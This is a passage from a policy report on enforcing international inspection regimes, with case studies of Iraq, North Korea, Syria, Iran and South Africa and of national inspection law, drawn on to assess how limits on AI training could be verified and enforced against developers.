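Automatic triggers raise *q* by making punishment the default, so that the violator's friends have to gather the votes to stop it. Some specialists want the Security Council to adopt a general rule, before the next case arises, that any state that fails to correct a breach must suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation for a time. Such a rule is probably easier to agree on while nobody knows which state it will apply to first, but the Council has never adopted one.

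Automatic penalties also punish false alarms, so they are safest when the facts are hard to dispute, as when guards turn inspectors away at a gate or an operator misses a reporting deadline. If the evidence is a statistical anomaly in a sample of chips, someone should judge it before any penalty applies. In the earlier example, about half of all alarms were false, so about half of the automatic penalties could have hit innocent parties.

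Refusing entry to inspectors needs its own penalty. If a violator can turn inspectors away, keep the gain *G* from cheating and suffer only a penalty *R* for the refusal, it benefits from cheating whenever *R* is smaller than *G*, however skilled the inspectors are. The IAEA can report a state when it cannot verify compliance, which provides a legal basis for acting on a refusal. But the agency has no set penalty for refusal, so a government planning a breach can only guess at *R*.

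Graduated steps, like those in Article XII, make it easier to win the first vote against a violator. Governments that would never agree to an oil embargo may agree to a deadline or a loss of voting rights, and the violator still has something to lose if it continues. But a deliberate cheat can use each step to gain time, so each needs a short deadline and a next step fixed in advance.

Withdrawing a benefit is also often easier than imposing a new penalty, and a supplier can sometimes do it alone. Snapback worked this way, with sanctions relief as the benefit that could be withdrawn. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* includes among its four historical cases a radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union built in breach of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States refused to conclude a new treaty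 on strategic weapons while the radar stood, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle it.

Roberts found few other cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime. Even in the Krasnoyarsk case, it is hard to know how much American pressure achieved by itself, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power by then and wanted better relations with the West.

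### Help or punishment

Scholars disagree about whether penalties should be central to a treaty. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in the 1990s that states generally intend to keep the agreements they sign. On their account, most breaches happen because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the money or skill to comply, or the required changes take time. Threats do little to fix these causes. Sanctions are expensive and hard to organise, so governments seldom use them. Chayes and Chayes preferred to manage compliance through open reporting, technical help, procedures for settling disputes and steady pressure on governments to explain themselves.

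The OPCW's early years fit this account well. At the end of 1999, almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing, and the United States was late with its industry declaration. According to Trapp, the organisation avoided calling this non-compliance, sent staff to help governments prepare their declarations and sometimes collected the documents on the spot. Albania missed its 2007 deadline for destroying 16 tons of chemical weapons and finished about ten weeks later. The reported cause was a burned-out incinerator, which a penalty would not have fixed. This approach is slow, though. In 2013, after ten years of organised assistance, 97 members had still not adopted all the domestic measures that the convention requires.

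George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that high compliance rates prove little about whether enforcement matters. Many treaties are shallow: they require little more than the parties would have done anyway, so states comply without being threatened. A deep agreement requires them to give up something they would otherwise do. The more each side gives up, the more it can gain by cheating while the other complies, and the stronger the punishment must be. Governments may also avoid deep agreements they know they couldn't enforce. If so, existing treaties make enforcement look less necessary than it is.

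The deterrence condition supports Downs and colleagues on this point, since the required *pq* rises with *G*. Their argument also limits what we can conclude from the OPCW's success with late declarations, because a government gains almost nothing by filing late. Help and persuasion were not enough when a member had a strong military reason to break the central rule, as Syria did. But the enforcement school's approach is less useful for a state that wants to comply and can't. Heavy penalties for honest mistakes will also make operators more reluctant to report their own errors, and inspectors will lose a useful source of information.

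Any state that believed it could win the AI race would give up a lot by accepting a limit on training, so the limit would need penalties. It would also produce many innocent breaches, such as out-of-date inventories. An inspectorate could handle both deliberate and innocent breaches by first offering help and setting a deadline for correction. A state that lacked skill or money would have reason to accept the help. A state that was cheating would have to expose the breach or miss the deadline, and missing it could trigger the penalty. However, a seven-hour training run would leave almost no time for this process.

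## What happened when states refused inspectors

Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran accepted international inspectors and later blocked or deceived them. Other governments responded with sanctions, bombing and negotiated deals, and in Syria's case by taking away its voting rights. South Africa, by contrast, gave up its nuclear weapons and then opened its records.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq had just lost a war when it accepted inspection. Under resolution 687 of April 1991, which set the terms of the ceasefire, it had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this and left the nuclear work to the IAEA. Iraq could not freely export oil until the Council agreed that it had disarmed.

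Iraq began to resist within weeks. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph lorries carrying away equipment for enriching uranium. The Council responded in August with resolution 707, which gave inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site, record or vehicle and let them fly anywhere in the country. Resolution 715, in October, added long-term monitoring of factories and laboratories, which Iraq did not accept for two years. On paper, these were probably the strongest rights any international inspectorate had held. Yet in September, between the two resolutions, a team found documents on nuclear weapons design in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi guards kept the inspectors in the car park for four days to get the documents back.

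Iraq's declarations were also false. Figures reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008) show that Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept another 85 undeclared, almost two thirds of the force. It declared no biological weapons at all. In March 1992 it admitted keeping some banned weapons, but said it had secretly destroyed them the previous summer. Nobody from the UN had watched, so inspectors had to dig up fragments, count them and compare the totals with import records.

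In June 1995 UNSCOM reported that it had a good overall picture of Iraq's missile and chemical programmes and that the remaining uncertainties did not suggest a hidden stock, according to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*. It was still unhappy with Iraq's account of its biological work. Inspectors had learned that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and Iraq could not account for 17 tonnes of it. Faced with this gap, Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had produced biological agents for military use, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted to filling bombs and warheads only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. It also handed over a large archive, which included new evidence on missiles and chemical weapons and showed that UNSCOM had been too confident about those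 programmes. Coe and Vaynman stress that the defection was luck, but inspectors had already exposed part of the secret by comparing Iraq's nutrient imports with the amounts it could account for.

The inspectors destroyed 57 missiles, 69 launchers, more than 38,500 chemical munitions and the whole biological weapons plant at Al-Hakam, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives. Coalition aircraft had not bombed Al-Hakam in 1991, because nobody outside Iraq knew what it was for.

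UNSCOM still could not certify that Iraq had disarmed. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, attributes this partly to Iraq's secret destruction of weapons and its policy of concealment. It also records that UNSCOM's last list of doubts included seven Iraqi-built missiles whose destruction inspectors could not confirm. The missiles were a minor military threat, but as long as they were unaccounted for, a hostile government could argue that Iraq was hiding more.

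Iraq also had less and less reason to cooperate. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright publicly rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In Lippitz and Strait's model, this lowered the chance that a compliant state would be left alone. In 1998 Congress made removing Saddam Hussein official US policy.

UNSCOM relied on governments for staff, aerial photographs and listening equipment because it was trying to track an organised Iraqi effort to hide things. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications for its own purposes. Iraq had made such accusations for years, and the reports made UNSCOM very hard to defend as neutral.

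In December 1998 UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left, and American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox. According to the Washington Institute's *Disarming Iraq* (1999), the operation "resulted in the death" of UNSCOM. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back, and for almost four years there were no inspectors in the country and no working monitoring cameras in its factories.

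Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was preparing to invade and the UN Security Council had offered Iraq a "final opportunity" in resolution 1441. Hans Blix, formerly of the IAEA, led UNSCOM's successor. In less than four months, its teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. They did find a missile whose range slightly exceeded the permitted limit, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of them. The IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Despite these findings, the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003.

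The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. The team found only scattered old munitions. Iraq's account of secret destruction, which hardly anyone had believed, was largely true. Inspection and sanctions had disarmed the country by the mid-1990s, but Iraq's earlier lies and missing records made this nearly impossible to prove.

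### North Korea from 1992

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement for more than six years. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and the country sent the IAEA its first report on its nuclear material on 4 May. In that report, it said it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams.

The agency could test this because one form of plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Samples from North Korea's plant gave several dates, so the country had separated plutonium more than once. The missing amount could have been grams or kilograms.

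Nuclear waste could have settled the question, since it preserves a record of what a plant has processed. American satellite images showed two undeclared structures of a kind often used to store it. According to the United Nations, North Korea had tried to disguise them by planting trees and taking other measures. When Blix asked to take samples at both places in late 1992, the North Korean minister replied that this would not be "normal" during such a visit, according to an IAEA account. North Korea also argued that the structures were military sites.

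Blix asked North Korea for a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea offered to keep discussing the inconsistencies but refused access, according to the United Nations. On 25 February the IAEA's board backed the request, and on 12 March North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave the treaty. The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In May the Security Council urged it to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions.

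The anti-nuclear group WISE reported at the time that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In a statement that the United Nations (1994) circulated, North Korea then claimed a "unique" status, halfway in and halfway out of the treaty. Under this status, inspectors could check that it had diverted nothing since February 1993, but they could not investigate its earlier activities, which were the subject of the dispute.

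In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. This destroyed much of the evidence about how long the fuel had been in use, and so about how much plutonium an earlier load might have produced. The United States prepared for sanctions and considered bombing the reactor, but then negotiated the Agreed Framework of October 1994. Under this deal, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and two power reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. It did not have to allow full inspection of its past nuclear activities until construction of the new reactors was well advanced.

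The deal rewarded a state that had refused inspectors. It also stopped known plutonium production for eight years, which neither the special inspection request nor the Security Council had managed. It broke down in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and cut off the oil. North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 6 January 2003 the IAEA's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, raised the prospect of Security Council action as a last resort, RFE/RL reported. Four days later North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. It said it needed to give only one day's notice because it had served the rest in 1993.

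The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council that February, but the Council did not act. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and the Council imposed broad sanctions five days later, more than thirteen years after the refusal. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges. The 2002 suspicion therefore had some basis, although the visit could not show how far the work had progressed by then. The IAEA has never determined how much plutonium North Korea had separated by 1992.

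### Syria

Syria obstructed two inspectorates. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert that the IAEA later judged to have been very likely a reactor. Syria cleared the ruins and built over them. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and they found particles of processed uranium. It then refused further visits. The IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance in 2011, but Russia and China kept the Security Council from acting.

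In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to strike the Syrian government. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. Within a year the OPCW and the UN had supervised the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war. No other threat in these cases led to so much physical disarmament so quickly.

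The declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued, often with chlorine. Syria could lawfully keep chlorine for civilian use, so the removal did not cover it. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in 2014 to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to identify the attackers. Access was slow and dangerous. After an attack in the town of Douma in April 2018, the team took two weeks to reach the site, which Syrian and Russian forces controlled by then.

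From 2015, a joint UN-OPCW body had the power to assign blame. It held the government responsible for several chlorine attacks and for a 2017 sarin attack that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and it blamed the Islamic State group for other attacks. Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in late 2017. OPCW members, who have no veto, voted 82 to 24 in June 2018 to give the task to the organisation's own staff. In April 2020 the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks. Syria then missed a 90-day deadline to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. In April 2021, more than seven years after the Ghouta attack, OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to take away Syria's voting rights.

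The United States bombed a Syrian airbase in 2017 and, with Britain and France, struck three sites in Syria in 2018. Reported chemical attacks became rare after that. The strikes may have helped, but by then the Syrian government had also recaptured many of the areas it had been attacking.

Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the OPCW in. The organisation said in 2025 that it had information on more than 100 sites that might have been involved in the chemical weapons programme. Assad had declared about two dozen. Inspectors had suspected for a decade that his declaration was incomplete, but he did not correct it even after Syria lost its vote in the OPCW.

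### Iran's access rules and how they came apart

The 2015 nuclear deal gave the IAEA daily access to Iran's enrichment plants and let it monitor enrichment levels electronically, along with the workshops that made centrifuges. Iran also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. The deal set deadlines for access to suspicious sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran and the agency could not settle a request within 14 days, a commission of the eight parties had seven more days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could together overrule Iran, Russia and China. The other nuclear agreements set no deadline for resolving a refusal, though critics of the deal objected that 24 days was too long.

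President Trump took the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, while Iran was complying. Iran later exceeded the deal's limits, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and removed many of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras in 2022. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to see it on the 13th. Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States joined in nine days later. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency has still not seen the plant and does not know exactly where it is.

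The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be running. Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, partly because the agency had not condemned the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026).

### The return of sanctions

Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day snapback process on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its safeguards obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo to restart cooperation. The Europeans thought the agreement inadequate because it set no dates for visits to the bombed sites, according to *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025). At that point the agency still had access to the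 Bushehr power plant and a research reactor in Tehran, neither of which had been bombed.

Only four of the UN Security Council's 15 members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions failed a week later by four votes to nine, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline* (2025). The sanctions returned on 28 September and included an arms embargo, a ban on enrichment, asset freezes and limits on nuclear and missile trade, Nichols reported in *UN Arms Embargo, Other Sanctions Reimposed on Iran Over Nuclear Programme* (2025).

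Snapback's voting rule prevented Iran's partners from blocking the return of UN sanctions, but snapback failed to regain access for inspectors. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement, and Russia and China weakened the restored sanctions by refusing to recognise them. The UN measures may also have hurt Iran less than the Europeans hoped, because it already faced heavy American sanctions.

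### War, and the position in November 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. A memorandum in June halted the war and gave the two sides 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, but they did not reach one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026), the 2025 strikes had set the programme back and halted enrichment, but key materials and technology had survived. The second round of attacks did not fundamentally change this.

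Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said in June that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the memorandum. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, contradicted him the same day, saying that visits would have to wait for a final agreement and the end of all sanctions (ANI 2026, *Iran*). In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council.

On 13 November Grossi reported to member states that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) says the agency could not verify Iran's 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one weapon. The agency aims to check such material every month but had not been able to for 17 months. Grossi's report also noted regular traffic around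 the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where the material is probably stored, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). The only plant inspectors had visited in the previous quarter was Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5% and was never the main concern.

Iran does not deny its safeguards obligations, and told the IAEA that it would resume them fully once "legal and actual conditions" allowed. It argues that no state can run normal inspections while the American president publicly threatens to bomb the places inspectors would visit. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also worries about leaks and complained to the agency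 about an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answered at the November board meeting that Iran was "stonewalling". They cited Grossi's repeated statements that no technical reason currently keeps inspectors away and that his teams have long been ready to return (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In his report, Grossi encouraged Iran to consider gradual steps.

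Iran's fear is reasonable. Trump said in November that he would "do it again", and Western officials told Bloomberg that the chance of new mass strikes had grown, according to Newsroom America's *FDD Brief* (2026). An inspection report that located the uranium would help an attacker, even if no inspector secretly passed on information. This is an extreme case of Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, and UNSCOM's history makes Iran's worry about espionage harder to dismiss.

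But the fear does not explain all of Iran's conduct. Iran had failed to account for the uranium traces and had removed cameras years before the first bomb fell. Gharibabadi's demand for an end to all sanctions also suggests that Iran is using access as a bargaining chip, because lifting sanctions would not protect a tunnel from an air strike. Iran's safeguards agreement has no exception for a state under threat, and any government with a dangerous enemy could use such an exception if it existed.

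### South Africa's open records

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and had begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme. The state dismantled the weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and accepted safeguards that September. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

Like Iraq, South Africa had destroyed its weapons without international witnesses and shredded the design documents. But it had kept the enriched uranium from the bombs, which inspectors could measure, and the enrichment plant's daily operating records, from which they could estimate how much the plant should have produced. South Africa let the inspectors visit places beyond those it had declared and speak to people who had worked on the programme, and it filled in its test shafts in the desert while they watched. The agency found the uranium total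 consistent with the plant's records and saw no sign that South Africa was hiding any.

Old production figures are never exact, so some gaps remained. South Africa's openness made them look like measurement error, whereas similar gaps in Iraq's figures looked like deceit. The government also wanted inspectors to believe it. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat had faded, and the leaders negotiating the end of apartheid hoped to end the country's isolation. Inspection confirmed a decision South Africa had already made, so the case is weak evidence about how to change an unwilling government's mind.

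### What force and sanctions achieved

Bombing worked best against large, fixed buildings. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in one night, and the 2025 strikes stopped Iran's enrichment. Bombing worked less well against small or hidden targets, such as Iraq's biological programme in 1991 and Iran's uranium today. The 1998 and 2025 bombings also ended or sharply reduced inspection. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA could estimate Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% to the nearest tenth of a kilogram, but it now cannot say where the material is.

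The threat of force sometimes secured cooperation that actual bombing ended. Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002 and Syria gave up its declared chemicals in 2013, in both cases to avoid an attack. Such a threat gives a government a reason to cooperate only if cooperation makes an attack less likely. It did for Syria, at least at first. Iraq's cooperation did not prevent the invasion, and Iranian officials now compare American accusations with those made against Iraq in 2003. They have some reason to doubt that opening the tunnels to inspectors would make them safer.

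Sanctions seem to have worked in Iraq, though outsiders learned this only after the war. They kept money and parts from the weapons programmes, and the government cooperated somewhat in the hope of relief until Washington made relief look unlikely. Ordinary Iraqis suffered greatly under them. The sanctions on North Korea came only after its first nuclear test, and the sanctions reimposed on Iran in 2025 have not brought inspectors back to its bombed sites.

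Deals have gotten inspectors better access than punishments have. The Agreed Framework and the 2015 Iran deal kept inspectors or their cameras at the most dangerous known plants for years. Both deals collapsed, with some blame on each side, and North Korea was probably cheating on the Agreed Framework. But inspectors could monitor these plants better while the deals lasted than at any time since.

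A state's refusal to admit inspectors was poor evidence of what it was hiding. Iraq had no stockpile of banned weapons during the four years when it kept inspectors out, yet the United States invaded it in 2003. North Korea expelled inspectors and built a bomb. Governments could not have told the two cases apart from the refusals alone.

Five countries are too few to support a general rule. Researchers study these cases because something went wrong or, in South Africa's case, unusually well. A government that quietly abandoned a plan for fear of inspectors would leave little evidence to study. Iraq faced inspectors, sanctions, flight bans and occasional bombing through most of the 1990s, so the effect of each can't be separated from the others. The five countries also differed in how much fissile material they already had, which great powers protected them and whether they had just lost a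 war. North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery, which made an American attack far riskier than one on Iraq. These cases show that bombing can leave inspectors without access and that late sanctions may achieve little, but they aren't enough to estimate how often bombing or sanctions would work against the next state that refuses inspectors.

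## Inspectors inside companies under national law

Iran kept the IAEA away from its bombed enrichment sites for 17 months, and no outside authority could make it open them. A company could not keep a national regulator out for long, because the government can revoke its licence, send police with a warrant to open the door, collect fines from its bank accounts, close the site or prosecute its managers. These steps need no vote among governments, and the company has no ally that could veto them. A state that wants to enforce its own law can therefore raise both the chance of punishment, *q*, and the penalty for refusal, *R*, far higher than a treaty body can.

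### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, stations its own inspectors at the plants full time. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), these resident inspectors have been at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher cites them as a precedent for auditors who would watch AI companies for banned research.

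Under NRC rules, the plant's owner must give the inspectors a rent-free office and immediate access on the same terms as regular employees. Staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming. A resident inspector can therefore arrive unannounced on any day, while the host of a chemical weapons challenge inspection gets at least 12 hours' warning.

A resident inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the operators about anything odd. The inspector then attends the plant's planning meeting, picks maintenance jobs or safety tests to watch, and walks through the buildings to check that valves, pumps and fire doors match the paperwork. Specialists from the regional office visit to inspect areas such as radiation protection. Residents also learn the plant's normal routine, which helps them notice when something is unusual.

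Resident inspectors cannot shut the plant down themselves. They report to the regional office, and the NRC can order a plant to stop at once if safety requires it. Many shutdowns need no order, because the licence lists the equipment that must work and how long the operator may run without it. The resident only has to check that the operator complies. For example, if an emergency diesel generator fails, the operator often has 72 hours to repair it before having to begin shutting down the plant.

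In March 1987, about a week after a tip, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed shut for two years. Operators had been sleeping on duty for at least five months while resident inspectors worked at the site. A few inspectors cannot watch every night shift, and operators wake up when an inspector walks in. A week was fast for a regulator, but it would be far too slow to stop a seven-hour training run.

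Inspectors who spend years among the people they inspect may start to see problems as the company does. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. To guard against this, the NRC limits a resident inspector's stay at one plant, usually to seven years, and restricts the shares its employees may own.

But the best-known case of leniency came from headquarters, so moving resident inspectors between plants would not have helped. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year. The company objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The agency's inspector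 general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the company expense.

The company later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution, and juries convicted two people of misleading the NRC. International inspectors have no comparable way to hold an individual official accountable for a false declaration.

### No inspector, no slaughter

American law goes further with meat. Government inspectors must examine livestock before slaughter and every carcass afterwards, and a plant cannot sell meat without their mark. If a manager threatens or obstructs an inspector, the Department of Agriculture can immediately suspend inspection, which stops production, without having to prove that any of the meat was bad.

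Most companies gain when an inspector stays away, but a US slaughterhouse loses a day's production because it cannot legally operate without one. In 2013, federal budget cuts threatened to furlough inspectors for up to 15 days, and the Department of Agriculture warned that more than 6,000 plants would have to close. The meat industry lobbied to keep the inspectors at work, and Congress provided $55 million to do so. If a law barred large training runs from starting without an inspector present, chip owners would have the same reason to want inspectors, since their chips would sit idle without them. Like advance approval, such a rule would also ease the time pressure of a fast run.

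An inspector's presence does not guarantee that anyone will act. At the Boar's Head meat plant in Jarratt, Virginia, inspectors recorded 69 breaches in about a year, including mould, insects and dripping water. The plant kept running until investigators linked it to a 2024 listeria outbreak that killed ten people. The low *q* was the government's choice, because it could have stopped production at any point.

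### When inspectors need a warrant

Companies have rights against their government that limit surprise inspections. In September 1975 an inspector from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, came to an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The agency had chosen the firm through its selection process and had received no complaint about it. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant, and the inspector did not have one.

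In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court sided with the owner. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises as well as homes, so inspectors generally need consent or a warrant to enter the private areas of an ordinary business. But this warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case. The agency can show that it chose the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria, without evidence that the firm has broken a rule. It can also get the warrant before the visit without telling the firm, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

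This suits the random sampling that an AI inspectorate would need anyway. Choosing among declared data centres at random is about as neutral as a plan can be, and inspectors could obtain warrants for the selected sites in advance. A visit based on suspicion of a particular company would need some evidence.

The Court makes an exception for "closely regulated" industries, whose owners should expect inspection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a warrantless police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, which had turned up stolen vehicles. For such a search to be lawful, the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry and need warrantless inspections to do it. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by giving owners notice that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

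In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four industries that it had recognised as closely regulated enough to inspect without a warrant: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard. It refused to add hotels, although governments have regulated innkeepers for centuries. AI development has a much shorter history of regulation and would probably not qualify either, at least at first. Congress could make it more likely to qualify by passing a detailed licensing law that told developers exactly what inspectors might see. Even then, an inspectorate would be wise to plan on getting warrants.

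### Obstruction fines in European raids

The European Commission enforces EU competition law partly through surprise visits to companies, known as dawn raids. Its officials may enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual turnover for obstructing them, and up to 10% for joining a cartel.

Refusing entry does not keep the officials out for long. National authorities must help them get in, with police if necessary, though some countries require a judge's approval first. The Commission can also add daily penalties until the company submits. If the 1% fine were the only consequence of refusal, a guilty company would do better to refuse whenever it saw more than a one-in-ten chance that the raid would lead to the maximum cartel fine.

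The 1% fine matters more for less obvious interference. In May 2006 officials sealed a room overnight at the energy company E.ON's offices in Munich, and in the morning the word "VOID" was visible on the seal. E.ON suggested innocent causes, including vibration and a cleaning product. The Commission fined it €38 million without having to show that anyone had taken a document, and the EU's courts upheld the fine. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because, during a raid, a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor.

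An AI developer could just as easily delete training logs. If destroying a log were itself an offence, inspectors would not have to reconstruct its contents. The penalty would still have to be large, because a company might willingly pay a fine of 1% of its turnover to hide a forbidden model.

### How national law carries out a treaty inspection

A treaty binds states, so each state needs a law that requires its companies to admit inspectors. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the United States no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but an American company can still withhold consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also checks where exported AI chips end up, handles such cases. According to BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, the company receives a written notice, including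 appropriate evidence or reasons from the accusing state, and has four hours to answer. If it does not consent, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant.

Four hours fits easily into the treaty's timetable, but persuading a judge may be harder. A criminal warrant requires probable cause, and the accusing government may not want to reveal enough of its intelligence to show it. The intercepted call and the worker's remark in Tucker's invented case might not have been enough.

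BIS also requires the company to provide a sample if the inspectors ask for one, though the analysis may be limited to whether the treaty's listed chemicals are present. Afterwards the company must tell BIS what the inspection cost it.

Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994* puts international inspectors under the authority of national ones by treating an OPCW inspector who accompanies a national inspector on a warrant as a "person assisting the national inspector". The act requires permits for facilities that handle the most dangerous chemicals, provides separate warrants for routine and challenge inspections, and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. Making or keeping chemical weapons carries life imprisonment. A company is responsible for what its employees do within their authority, unless it shows that it took reasonable precautions.

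Under this arrangement, the foreign team has the full backing of domestic law, and the host controls who enforces it. But national law works much less well when the government itself is the violator. The Australian act binds the government but exempts it from prosecution. The 1998 American law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. A rival state would therefore want its own evidence, or a neutral inspectorate's, that a government was not protecting a favoured AI company or running a secret project itself.

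### What governments can demand of AI developers

In December 2026, governments had much weaker powers over AI developers than over reactors or slaughterhouses. The table lists the main compulsory powers alongside two voluntary arrangements.

| Arrangement | Can the company refuse? | What refusal costs | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not lawfully | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission, under confidentiality rules |
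| California's SB 53 | Not lawfully, but it only has to publish and report | Up to $1 million per violation | The public sees safety plans; state officials see incident reports |
| US Federal Trade Commission demand | It can contest the demand before the agency and in court | Contempt of court, if it defies a judge's order | Agency staff, and the public if a case goes to trial |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Yes | No legal penalty in the arrangement itself | The evaluators, then the public after redactions |
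| White House accord | Yes | No stated penalty | The company and its auditor |

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest of these powers over the models themselves. It covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and requires developers of the most powerful ones to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model is among the most powerful if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

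The Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The developer must then give access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code. The Commission can also investigate serious risks after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Depending on what it finds, it can require the developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. The fines in the table apply to ignoring a request or blocking an evaluation as well as to breaking the main rules.

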